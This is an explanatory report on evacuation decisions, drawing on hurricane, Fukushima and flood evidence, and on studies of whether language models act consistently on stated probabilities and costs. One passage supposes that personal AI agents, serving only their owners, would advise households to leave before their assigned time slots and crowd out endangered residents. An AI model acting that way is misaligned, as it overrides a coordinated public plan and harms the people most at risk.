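In September 2005, less than a month after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, forecasts put Hurricane Rita on course for the Texas coast near Houston. Officials estimated that more than 2.5 million people left, according to the National Weather Service. *Reflection on Lessons Learned* (Baker, 2017) puts the number at nearly 3.7 million. Rita then turned north and came ashore near the Louisiana border, sparing Houston a direct hit.

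Knabb, Brown and Rhome (2006), in *Tropical Cyclone Report*, attribute seven deaths directly to Hurricane Rita. The evacuation killed far more people. US Deadly Events' *2005 — Sep 22-24, Hurricane Rita, FL Keys, Louisiana and especially Texas* lists published counts of 60, 90 and 107. Its own breakdown of all Rita-related deaths attributes 55 to 60 to heat, illness and other health problems, most of them during the evacuation. Another 23 people died when a bus carrying care-home residents caught fire near Dallas. The bus had 38 passengers and was in its 15th hour on the road, according to The Texas Tribune's *Charting a Better Exit Strategy for Fragile Populations*.

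Officials had to judge case by case whether the evacuation had caused a death. It clearly had in the bus fire, but this was much less clear for five people over 65, all with medical problems, who died in Walker County, most of them in stalled cars without air conditioning. "Who's to say whether they would have died at home," the local justice of the peace told reporters (Associated Press, *Number of Deaths Related to Rita Difficult to Determine*, 2005). At an ordinary death rate of about 0.7% a year, roughly 140 of 2.5 million people would die in any three days, so some of the deaths on the road would probably have happened anyway.

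The risk of death per evacuee comes to between about 0.002% (the lowest death count divided by the highest number of evacuees) and about 0.004% (the highest count divided by the lowest number). That is close to the 0.005% assumed for most of the town's residents. But the risk was uneven, since even by the highest count, more than a fifth of the deaths were on that one bus.

Evacuating the coast before Rita probably saved many lives, even though perhaps a hundred people died in the evacuation and seven in the storm. In Louisiana, the storm surge (seawater that the wind pushes ashore) destroyed almost every building in several coastal communities, yet Knabb and colleagues record only one drowning in the state. Hurricane Audrey killed hundreds of people in 1957, and the National Weather Service's Lake Charles office attributes the difference to better preparation and response to warnings. The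 case for leaving inland Houston was much weaker, because many of the people who left were not at risk of storm-surge flooding.

### Moving patients and care-home residents

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, staff at care homes in Minamisoma evacuated their residents. The homes were outside the compulsory evacuation zone, but people feared radiation, and food, fuel and medical supplies were running short. Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, followed 328 residents of five homes, mostly until the end of the year. Of these, 75 died, a death rate 2.7 times the rate before the earthquake. At the earlier rate about 28 would have died, so there were about 47 extra deaths, or 14% of the residents.

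The 14% death rate among frail patients who were moved covers most of a year, and the study had no comparison group of patients who stayed. The earthquake itself, the cold and the shortages may have caused some of the deaths, so moving may have killed fewer than 14%. This matters because if moving did kill 14% of patients, no forecast could justify moving them away from a flood that would kill 10%.

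The differences between homes suggest that much of the danger was avoidable. Three homes left without government help and sent residents 300 km or more to places that weren't ready for them, where they slept on mattresses on the floor and had no medical supplies for three days. Deaths rose three- to fourfold in two of the three. One home had medical staff, suitable vehicles and government support, and moved its residents only once. Its death rate didn't rise. The fifth home had similar vehicles and government support, but its deaths still rose almost fourfold, perhaps because its residents were sicker. Good organisation may therefore not be enough. The distance travelled had no detectable effect on deaths.

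Hospitals had similar losses. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* reports that more than 50 patients died from causes such as kidney failure and hypothermia during or soon after hurried bus journeys that interrupted their care.

*Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?* compares the two dangers in days of life lost, for 191 residents and 184 staff at three homes. The residents lost 11,000 days in total, or about 58 days each, because of the hurried evacuation. If everyone had stayed until a planned evacuation in June, residents and staff would have lost 27 days in total to radiation. Even with a dose of 100 millisieverts each, far more than they would have received by June, they would have lost 5,800 days. By this comparison, staying was safer only if the homes could have kept their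 residents warm, fed and treated in the meantime.

Studies of American hurricanes have larger samples and somewhat better comparisons. Dosa, Hyer and colleagues (2012), in *To evacuate or shelter in place*, compared nursing-home residents exposed to Katrina, Rita, Gustav and Ike with residents of the same homes in the two previous years. They also used a statistical method meant to separate the effect of evacuation from other differences between homes that evacuated and homes that didn't. They found that evacuation significantly increased later illness and death. According to testimony to the US Senate Special Committee on Aging, there were 277 extra deaths within 30 days among the study's 36,389 residents, but that figure includes residents who weren't evacuated.

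*The Effects of Evacuation on Nursing Home Residents With Dementia* (Brown, Dosa and colleagues, 2012) reports that deaths among residents with severe dementia who left before Hurricane Gustav increased by 2.8% at 30 days and 3.9% at 90 days. These figures are probably percentage points, which would put them close to the 3% assumed for the town's patients.

People in better health seem to face a much smaller risk. *The Relationship Between Evacuation and Health Care Outcomes Among Assisted Living Residents* (Hua, Patel and colleagues, 2024) covers 25,130 older Floridians in assisted living during Hurricane Irma in 2017, and compares those who evacuated with matched residents who stayed. Evacuees had 16% higher odds of visiting an emergency department within 30 days, but their death rate wasn't significantly different. The town therefore shouldn't apply the patients' 30% threshold to everyone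 over 65.

Staying can also be deadly. Dosa, Skarha and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between Exposure to Hurricane Irma and Mortality and Hospitalization in Florida*, compared 61,564 nursing-home residents exposed to Irma with a similar group from 2015. Brown University's *When disasters strike, nursing home residents face considerable risk* (2020) reports 262 more deaths within 30 days among those exposed. The study didn't separate residents who left from those who stayed, but some died because they stayed. In one home near Miami, 12 people died after the air conditioning lost power, though the storm had otherwise left the building unharmed. Florida then required every long-term care facility to have backup power for cooling (*Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations Among Florida Nursing Home Residents After Hurricane Irma*). A town that wants its patients to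 stay needs generators, medicine and enough staff to keep them safe.

### Clearance time and the last useful forecast

Clearance time is how long everyone who is leaving takes to get out of danger after the evacuation order. In the town it is 24 hours. Spreading the message, packing and collecting people without cars take about 12 hours. Driving takes the other 12, because the district's 6,000 cars must cross a bridge that carries 500 an hour.

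Suppose the river is expected to cover the road beyond the bridge at 6 p.m. on Thursday. The mayor must give the order by 6 p.m. on Wednesday and takes three hours to decide, so the agent must make its recommendation by 3 p.m. It may be worth waiting until then for better forecasts, but Thursday morning's forecast will come too late for a full evacuation. The agent should include the deadline in its recommendation, because a mayor who sees only "15%" might reasonably wait until the next morning to decide.

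People evacuating from a hurricane need to be off the road before strong winds arrive, which can be long before the storm's centre does. Hurricane Rita's tropical-storm-force winds reached up to 180 nautical miles from its centre, so at its speed of about 10 knots they could arrive 18 hours before landfall. Knabb and colleagues give this as one reason forecasters issued the hurricane watch 58 hours before landfall and the warning 40 hours before.

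The longer a city takes to clear, the earlier it must decide whether to evacuate, and the less accurate the forecast it has to use. In the ten years before Rita, the average error in the official forecast of an Atlantic storm's position was 202 nautical miles three days ahead, 138 two days ahead and 75 one day ahead. A city that can clear in two days instead of three can use a forecast with an average error about a third smaller. Forecasts of Rita's track were too far south on 20 and 21 September, when people were deciding whether to leave. The models corrected this early on the 22nd, when the roads were already full.

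Regnier's *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (2008) studies this trade-off with a model of storm movement based on past hurricane tracks. If officials accept no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms. With calibrated forecasts, the average probability of a strike when they order an evacuation would be at most 24%. That could justify moving people whose threshold is 1%, but not patients whose threshold is 30%. Clearing an area faster reduces both missed evacuations and false alarms, which is why Regnier's later work found that saving even six hours can be valuable.

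Frail patients are the hardest case because evacuating them takes the longest and is justified only at the highest flood probability. If moving them takes 48 hours, the agent must decide on Tuesday, when the forecast probability may well be below 30% even if a flood is coming. The town can avoid this problem by giving patients somewhere safe nearby. Suppose moving them to an upper floor takes two hours, carries a 0.2% risk of death and cuts their risk of dying in a flood from 10% to 2%. Moving them upstairs is then justified when the flood probability is above 0.2/(10 − 2), or 2.5%, and the agent can wait until Thursday to decide.

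### Who leaves, who stays and who leaves without an order

Some people stay home despite an evacuation order. After Hurricane Sandy struck the US east coast in 2012, about half of the drownings were in flooded homes in areas where officials had ordered evacuation by the day before landfall, according to *Deaths Associated with Hurricane Sandy*. The figure covers only deaths recorded by the Red Cross, but it suggests that many of the people who most needed to evacuate were still at home.

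Surveys give some idea of why some households stay despite evacuation orders. *Pet Ownership and Evacuation Prior to Hurricane Irene* summarises a study of households under mandatory flood evacuation orders in Yuba County, California. Households with children were twice as likely to leave as those without. Households were more likely to stay if they had more dogs or cats, if an older person headed them or, more surprisingly, if the head was better educated. A shelter that accepts dogs may therefore persuade some families to leave when a sterner message wouldn't.

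Location data cover far more people than a survey, but don't show why people left or stayed. *Location intelligence reveals the extent, timing, and spatial variation of hurricane preparedness* mapped neighbourhoods in Harris County, which includes most of Houston, and identified areas where few residents left and few made trips that would suggest they were preparing to stay. Some of those residents may have had no car or money and others may have judged their homes safe, but the map doesn't distinguish between them. An agent could still use such a map to decide where the town should send wardens and supplies first.

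People also leave without an order, which is sometimes called shadow evacuation. Before Rita, the mandatory order for the Texas coast took effect at 6 p.m. on Wednesday 21 September. According to the National Weather Service, people who left earlier that day had already jammed the roads around Houston and Galveston. Many were inland residents who feared another Katrina. Public Health Watch (2026) reports that even residents north of Houston began to leave, and that people from the most exposed places, such as Galveston, were stuck behind them.

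### Late decisions in Valencia and Kerr County

On 29 October 2024, floods in eastern Spain killed 231 people (Marco, 2026, *La jueza de la dana cierra el curso judicial*). Spain's weather agency had issued its highest warning for parts of Valencia province that morning, but the regional government didn't send an alert to mobile phones until 20:11, when water had already filled streets in many towns.

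In October 2026, a judge in Valencia found "clear signs" that Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister in charge of emergencies, and her deputy Emilio Argüeso could have prevented deaths in the district of La Torre, as RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios" de que Pradas y Argüeso podrían haber evitado muertes en Valencia* (2026) reports. She also called the deaths evidence of negligence and ordered more evidence to be gathered, according to Europa Press's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios" de que las muertes* (2026). She is still investigating, and neither finding is a verdict.

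Pitarch (2026) reports in *Mazón se estrena ante la jueza de la dana* that Carlos Mazón, the regional president at the time, accepts a role in managing the emergency only from 20:00, and even then only hypothetically. He denies causing the 41 deaths after that time. If only 41 people died after 20:00, most of the victims were dead before the phone alert went out, and better wording in the alert couldn't have saved them.

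On this evidence, the general weather warning was adequate, but the officials with authority to alert the public acted too late, which made this a failure of communication. It's less clear whether the forecast probability required for an alert was also set too high, because the findings reported so far concern the officials' conduct. A written trigger, such as a river level at which the alert goes out, would have left less room for delay or for arguments about who was in charge.

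The Guadalupe River flooded Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp in Kerr County, Texas, before dawn on 4 July 2025, killing 25 campers and two counsellors. The National Weather Service had issued a flash-flood warning for the county at 1:14 a.m. State lawmakers published an investigation in June 2026. *Report heading to Texas leaders cites Camp Mystic emergency planning failures* (Gainey, 2026) says the investigation focuses mainly on the camp's poor preparation. One of the investigators discussed the camp's "cascading failures" in an interview for *One year after Hill Country floods, report details 'cascading failures' at Camp Mystic* (Asch, 2026).

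*Texas lawmakers issue final Camp Mystic investigative report* (Nogueras Ramos, 2026) reports that lawmakers said they had already passed laws to address all but one of the deficiencies. A criminal investigation is also under way. State police said in an affidavit that they believed camp leaders had committed crimes including manslaughter, according to *Texas Rangers pursuing Camp Mystic criminal investigation* (DeGuzman, 2026).

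The main failure at the camp seems to have been the plan for acting on a warning. The forecast was also limited, because a warning in the middle of the night leaves little time, but walking the children uphill didn't need much. If a flood would kill 5% of the children in their cabins and the walk carries a 0.001% risk of death, waking them is justified once the chance of a flood exceeds 0.02%. A flash-flood warning would be enough, without anyone having to judge how bad the night would get. These findings about one camp don't explain the other deaths in the county.

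### When everyone acts on the same forecast

The risk from evacuating, treated so far as a fixed number, depends partly on how many other people leave. Suppose 12,000 households live further from the river, where the flood won't reach, and each has one car. If they leave at the same time as the 6,000 riverside households, the 18,000 cars need 36 hours to cross the bridge. If the river covers the road 18 hours after the first cars set off, only half of the cars will get out, leaving an average of 3,000 riverside cars in the queue. If only the riverside households had left, all 6,000 of their cars would have crossed in 12 hours.

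The rule that was right for one household is wrong when inland households also leave and traffic backs up. Suppose a flood kills 2% of the people it catches in their cars, and a riverside resident who leaves has a 50% chance of still being in the queue when it comes. Leaving then adds one percentage point to the resident's risk of dying if there is a flood, while staying at home carries a risk of 0.5%. Leaving is therefore more dangerous than staying at every forecast probability, although it would be much safer if the inland households stayed at home.

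Rita is the clearest evidence for this kind of congestion, though it was less extreme than the example. The National Weather Service notes that officials gave the order early enough for residents to get away before the storm. Most of the deaths came from the journey itself, which put frail passengers through long hours in the heat.

The evidence on congestion is about people. What follows about personal agents, meaning software that acts for one household, is inference.

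People hear a forecast at different times, talk to neighbours and hesitate, which spreads out their departures. Personal agents could remove that delay. If thousands of them use the same forecast and the same 1% threshold, they will all advise leaving within minutes of an update that exceeds it. One stray run in a 50-run ensemble is 2% of the runs, which would be enough to trigger that advice, and the resulting departures could fill the road. Agents that look for a faster route could also all choose the same side road.

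Households without an agent would suffer most. Suppose half of the 18,000 households have an agent and leave immediately. Their 9,000 cars would occupy the bridge for the full 18 hours, and nobody else would get out, including 3,000 riverside households. Their places on the bridge would have gone to inland families who were in no danger but whose agents reacted fastest.

### Phased orders and coordinated departure

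In a phased evacuation, officials tell the people in most danger to leave first and others to wait. In a coordinated departure, they give each household a time slot. The table applies both methods to the same bridge and flood. Its figures are calculated, not taken from real evacuations.

| Departure | Riverside cars out in time | In the queue when the road floods | Still at home |
|---|---|---|---|
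| Everyone leaves at once | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Each household picks a random time within 36 hours | 3,000 | almost none | 3,000 |
| Phased order, and everyone complies | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Phased order, but half the inland households leave at once | 4,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Time slots, riverside households first | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |

Random departure times need no central organiser, so personal agents could adopt them without waiting for the town. They get no more riverside cars out, but the people who don't escape are at home instead of in traffic, which is safer on the assumptions above. Giving riverside households priority helps much more. Time slots also reduce waiting in traffic, which the table doesn't show. If all 6,000 riverside cars set off as soon as they receive a phased order, each waits about six hours on average. With slots, people can spend those hours at home, which matters a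 great deal in weather like Houston's during Rita.

There is little good evidence that these methods work. Baker reports that Texas changed its evacuation plans after Rita and had better outcomes in later storms, but the state made several changes and the storms differed, so the improvement may not be due to the new plans. The changes included five regional evacuation plans, according to Risk and Resilience Hub's *Evacuation Planning In Texas Before and After Hurricane Rita*. Domestic Preparedness argues that officials have more targeted options than evacuating a whole city or telling everyone to stay. This applies to the town, where residents and patients need different instructions.

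A phased order depends on inland households waiting when they are asked to. The town's agent should message them at the same time as riverside households, or slightly earlier, with a map of where the water could reach and the reason they are safer at home. It must not understate their risk to keep the road clear, because people who catch it doing so will have good reason to ignore the next message. It should also assume that some will leave anyway. If a fifth of the inland households do, the driving time rises from 12 hours to nearly 17, and the mayor must give the order about five hours earlier.

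Any household can gain by leaving before its time slot, and a personal agent that considers only its owner's safety would probably recommend doing so. The town could ask suppliers to make their agents follow the slots, but it would still need police at the bridge to turn back cars that arrive early. It should also assign slots by address, whether or not a household has an agent, and send wardens to riverside homes that haven't confirmed theirs.

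## Whether language models act on the probabilities they are given

So far the town's agent has followed its rule exactly. A fixed-rule computer does so because comparing the forecast with the 5% threshold takes one line of code. A language model that reads the same forecast and the same costs in a written prompt gives its decision as text, and that decision may not follow from the numbers. (All the town's figures in this section are illustrative.)

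### Telling a wrong probability from a wrong action

Suppose the true chance of a flood is 12%, so leaving the gates open costs 28,000 more on average than closing them. A language model that leaves them open may have estimated the chance wrongly, or it may have estimated it correctly and still chosen the option with the higher average cost. A better forecast would correct only the first error.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measure these errors separately. They ask a model for a probability and, in another conversation, for an action. They also work out the implied action, which is the one that would be best if the model's stated probability were right. Total regret is the extra average cost of the model's action compared with the best action, and it splits into two parts:

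total regret = belief loss + optimization residual,

belief loss = cost of the implied action − cost of the best action,

optimization residual = cost of the model's action − cost of the implied action.

All three costs are averages under the true probability. With a true chance of 12%, the town's gates give these results.

| Stated probability | Model's action | Belief loss | Optimization residual | Total regret |
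|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Leaves gates open | 28,000 | 0 | 28,000 |
| 12% | Leaves gates open | 0 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 4% | Closes gates | 28,000 | −28,000 | 0 |
| 8% | Closes gates | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The residual is negative when the model acts better than its stated probability implies, perhaps because it used a different probability from the one it reported. The wrong probability in the last row causes no loss, because 8% and 12% are both above the threshold. Sun and colleagues divide each figure by the largest regret possible in the problem, so that 0 means no loss and 1 means the worst possible error.

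### Strong models on problems with known answers

Sun and colleagues showed models a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and asked about a new case. They built the tables so that they knew the true probability, which ranged from 2% to 98%, and set costs that gave nine thresholds from 10% to 90%.

When they worked through the problem before answering, four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) made no consequential errors with one feature or none. With five features, each had a total regret of about 0.02, mostly from belief loss. Some of that loss may reflect a different but reasonable reading of the table. When the researchers treated the observed frequency among exactly matching cases as the truth, average regret across all the models fell by 25%.

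Models that answered without reasoning made more errors in the choice itself. GPT-5.5's total regret rose to 0.034 with five features, and more than half of it was optimization residual. For Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a smaller open model, total regret was 0.093, and the residual made up about two thirds of it.

The most direct test of whether a model acts on a given probability used only GPT-5.5. The researchers removed the evidence, gave the model the probability it had stated earlier, and asked only for the action. The model chose the action implied by that probability every time with reasoning and 87.7% of the time without it. Its wrong choices tended to occur where the options were close in value, since the average loss per error was 0.022, compared with about 0.05 if the errors had been spread evenly over the cases.

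Results from simple gambles are similar. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took 99% of the gambles that were better on average than a sure amount and 3% of those that were worse. Grok 4.3 took 97% and 9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more cautious, turning down about one in six favourable gambles, while the older GPT-4o-mini took more than half of the unfavourable ones. These gambles appear to have had even odds, so they are a weak test for an agent that must act on a 5% chance of a hazard.

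### Training a model to issue hail warnings

Sun and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a simulated warning task. They used HailFinder, a network of 56 linked probabilities that experts built to forecast severe weather. The model read short descriptions of seven atmospheric conditions, estimated the chance of significant or severe hail around Denver, and decided whether to issue a warning given stated losses. The network supplied the true probability for each set of conditions.

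The researchers tried four kinds of training and tested each on 500 new sets of conditions. The table shows the change from the untrained model, so a negative figure is an improvement. The model decided in a separate conversation in one test format and just after stating its probability in the other.

| What the training rewarded | Belief loss | Total regret, separate conversation | Total regret, after stating a probability |
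|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities only | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Good decisions only | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Both, on separate examples | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Accurate probabilities, then matching actions | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Training on probabilities alone made the stated probabilities much better but barely improved the warnings when the model decided in a separate conversation. A 0.101 rise in the optimization residual cancelled most of the gain from the better probabilities. Training on decisions alone produced the best warnings in that format but hardly improved the stated probabilities. The model seems to have learned which conditions call for a warning without learning how likely hail was.

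This matters to a town that wants to use one model for several actions. A model with a good record of hail warnings may still state poor probabilities, which would mislead the officials deciding on an evacuation. Accurate probabilities don't guarantee good warnings either.

The results also varied by model. When Sun and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.1 8B, rewarding accurate probabilities made its hail warnings worse, even when it had just stated its probability. Both models are small, and HailFinder simplifies Colorado weather, so these effects may differ in size for a larger model or real storms.

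### Six small models that contradicted themselves

A town might prefer a small model that runs on its own computers, because it is cheap and works without an internet connection. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small models, three sizes each of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, with up to 12 billion parameters. They used 20 public datasets to write 200 cases, such as one about a student who may drop out of university.

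The researchers first asked each model for a probability. Then, in a new conversation, they gave it the same case with the costs of each error and asked for a probability and an action together. The costs set five probability thresholds for acting, from 9% to 91%. The researchers described each decision in eight ways, including as an insurance purchase, a bet and a choice about whether to intervene.

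When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same reply. A coin toss would contradict it half the time. Larger models did hardly any better. Asking for step-by-step working reduced the contradictions to 5–8% of cases for Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models.

The stated probabilities also changed once the costs appeared, although the evidence hadn't. For direct answers, the shift was 16 to 24 percentage points beyond what random variation would explain. A shift that large could move a 15% estimate across the town's threshold.

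In another test, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs in half of the cases with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one stating how long the intervention takes. The correct response to these cases was to name what was missing and make no decision. When models answered directly, they correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11–43% of all cases. Always answering "nothing is missing" would have scored 50%, so the models must have mislabelled many complete cases too. Step-by-step working and a worked example helped the larger models, but none of them exceeded 87%.

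The researchers then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on examples of the task that paired each model's own earlier probability with the action that followed from it. After learning to show their working, the three models that had already done well step by step contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar wording. Models trained to answer directly learned to spot missing costs. The smallest Gemma got 85% correct, and the others got at least 93%.

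The decision rule transferred well to new subjects but poorly to new ways of describing the costs. When training left out one type of description, the models that answered directly still contradicted themselves in 16–43% of cases. Three of the six models that showed their working did worse on those descriptions than they had before training. A model trained on flood costs written as losses might therefore fail if someone rewrites the same costs as an insurance premium. The probabilities, by contrast, were almost as stable with new descriptions but shifted two or three times as much with new subjects.

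Splitting the work between two fine-tuned models gave the best results for five of the six models tested. One checked whether any cost was missing, and the other made the decision when none was. Together they handled 88–99% of cases correctly.

### The cost ratio a model uses when nobody states one

The town's 5% threshold implies that a missed flood is 19 times as bad as a needless closure. If the prompt says only "close the gates if the flood risk is serious", the model has to supply its own ratio.

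Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, worked out such hidden ratios for emergency medicine. They tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek V4, each at three levels of reasoning. For 1,248 versions of written patient cases, they asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, separately, whether the patient should go to hospital now. They then found the probability threshold that best explained each model's decisions. A model that sends patients to hospital whenever its own estimate exceeds 9% behaves as if a missed emergency were ten times as bad as a needless visit.

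When the prompt stated no ratio, the models ranged from moderately to strongly cautious. The ratio they acted on differed between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. According to the paper, clinicians could not easily have predicted it.

ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, may have missed emergencies largely because it wasn't told how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless visit. Ramaswamy and colleagues had found that it caught only 48% of emergencies and made needless referrals in about 10% of other cases. Yet GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly used, was good at ranking patients by risk. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% without more needless referrals. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the 64 emergencies in that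 analysis appear to be 16 versions each of four written cases. Yamin and colleagues also couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, whose instructions aren't public.

Stating a ratio worked better for some models than for others. Across seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely even with minimal reasoning, while GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models did so only when they reasoned. The two Claude models always moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. Giving the models the threshold as a probability instead of a ratio produced similar results. A flood agent often works near those extremes. For example, moving the town's emergency vehicles at a 1% chance of flooding corresponds to a ratio of 99 to 1.

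In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models about kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They set thresholds for acting at 5% (the same as the town's), 10%, 20% and 33%, and described each as a probability, a pair of costs or a bet. From each model's answers to 16 prompts per case, they estimated the probability at which it was equally likely to act or not. GPT-5.6 Terra came closer to its instructed thresholds than Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B, the other two models whose thresholds they plotted. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when acting meant placing a bet, although the stakes were the same.

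If an operator never states a ratio, the model's own threshold can be expensive. In the earlier example, the forecast gives 10% on 40 of the 1,000 days and 60% on 20. The town's rule closes the gates on all 60 of those days. A model that behaves as if the threshold were 20% would close them on only 20, which costs the town an average of 800,000. Each decision to leave the gates open at 10% would look reasonable to someone reading the log. The threshold could also change suddenly if the supplier replaced the model or the town chose a cheaper reasoning level.

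Yamin and colleagues recommend testing a model at several stated ratios, not only at its default. Testing only the default could reject a model that would follow the town's ratio if given it, or pass one whose default happens to suit the town but doesn't change when the costs do.

### Confidence that doesn't affect the action

In some tests, models barely respond to penalties for wrong answers. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, exam questions that they could answer or skip. A right answer earned one point, a skipped question earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost *λ* points. A model should answer only when its confidence is at least *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is 91% when *λ* is 10.

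Wang and colleagues raised the penalty as high as 100, but the models almost never skipped a question. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made hardly any difference. These results look much worse than Sun and colleagues', but most of the models were older or smaller, and the decision was different. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models have a deep-seated tendency to answer every question, which wouldn't necessarily affect a choice between closing gates and leaving them open.

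The appearance of the evidence can also change what a model does. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked twelve leading models questions that nobody can reliably answer, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could make a prediction, search for more information or decline. They made a prediction 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54% when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators. In another comparison, a panel of invented numbers had almost the same effect as a real one. The models made a prediction in 24.5% of cases with no panel, 36.8% with the invented panel and 37.6% with the real one, while the probabilities they stated barely changed.

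The effect came mainly from three of the twelve models, and four never made a prediction with any panel. Aggarwal also asked about rain ten days ahead but considers that the weakest part of the study, because ensemble forecasts have some skill at that range and a model may be right to use them. A flood agent is also supposed to act on uncertain forecasts. A convincing dashboard can change a model's action without changing its probability, so the town would miss the problem if it tested only the probabilities.

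Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied one small model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a maze drawn in text. They used the model's internal activity to estimate where it represented itself in the maze, and its moves to infer which positions it preferred. They measured how much value each move lost compared with the best move for that estimated position. The loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards. In three of the failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into the wall anyway. The test is narrow because it covers one model in one maze, but the benefit of reasoning agrees with the results for GPT-5.5.

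### Tests of the whole warning chain

Each of these experiments isolates a single decision. SIREN-Bench, introduced in *SIREN* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to testing an agent on the whole job. It uses US records of extreme weather in 2021, and its 600 questions, of 19 types, cover 12 families of hazard, including floods. Most questions ask an agent to identify an event, predict where and when it will develop, estimate the damage or decide how to respond, while 24 require all four steps for the same event.

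The 160 decision questions are of five types:

- choosing the operation code for a current alert
- writing an instruction for the public
- selecting projects to reduce future damage
- describing the federal help that an event requires
- choosing sites for disaster recovery centres

Ni and colleagues tested five existing weather agents and four versions of their own agent, SIREN, each running on Qwen3.7-Plus, GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The best overall score on the separate steps was 0.443 out of 1. On the decision questions, the best existing agent scored 0.269 and the best version of SIREN, which trained small predictive models on earlier cases, scored 0.554. The full chain was tested only with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the best score was 0.379, from a version that looked up similar past events.

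The benchmark averages exact matches with partial credit for near misses, so a score of 0.443 doesn't mean that the agent was right 44% of the time. A language model graded the open-ended answers, and human reviewers found its grades reasonable in only 67–74% of cases. The low scores still suggest that agents running on these cheaper models aren't ready to handle warnings alone. Ni and colleagues intend theirs to support professionals who keep the authority to decide.

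The benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent correctly weighs the cost of acting against the loss from failing to act. Its sample questions state neither, and the reference answers come largely from what agencies recorded at the time. If an agent disagrees with the agency, nobody can tell whether it misread the weather or applied a different ratio of cost to loss. The cases also come mainly from events that happened, so the scores show little about how often an agent would raise an alarm on a quiet day. Researchers could split an agent's regret as Sun and colleagues do if the benchmark added quiet days, a probability for each case and explicit values of *C* and *L*.

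### How far the tests cover current models

The table lists the models in each study, because results for a small or older model may not hold for a newer one.

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, synthetic cases | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, four Gemini 3-series models, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B |
| Sun and colleagues, hail warnings | Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B |
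| Yamin and colleagues, missing costs and fine-tuning | Gemma 4 (three sizes), Qwen3.5 (three sizes) |
| Yamin and colleagues, emergency triage | GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini, Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash |
| Smolin and Wilder | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Gemma 3 (three sizes), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B |
| Ni and colleagues | Qwen3.7-Plus, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |

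None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. *System1-Arena* (2026) includes both in a comparison of models on quick decisions, but it reports accuracy and probability scores, not how models respond to stated costs. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 81% of questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 80%. Their lowest scores, 62% and 58% respectively, were on what appear to be forecasting questions. Stronger models generally followed a stated ratio better in the other studies, so the newest models may do better than their predecessors, but a town would have to test that itself.

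### Moving the decision rule into ordinary code

The town can avoid the question by having the language model gather evidence and ordinary code handle the threshold and the comparison. Results from Sun and colleagues can be used to test this design, because belief loss is the regret that would remain if code applied the rule to the model's stated probability. The table compares the two arrangements on the cases with five features.

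| Model | Regret if the model decides | Regret if code applies the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, no reasoning | 0.093 | 0.031 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 0.057 | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.034 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.016 | 0.026 |

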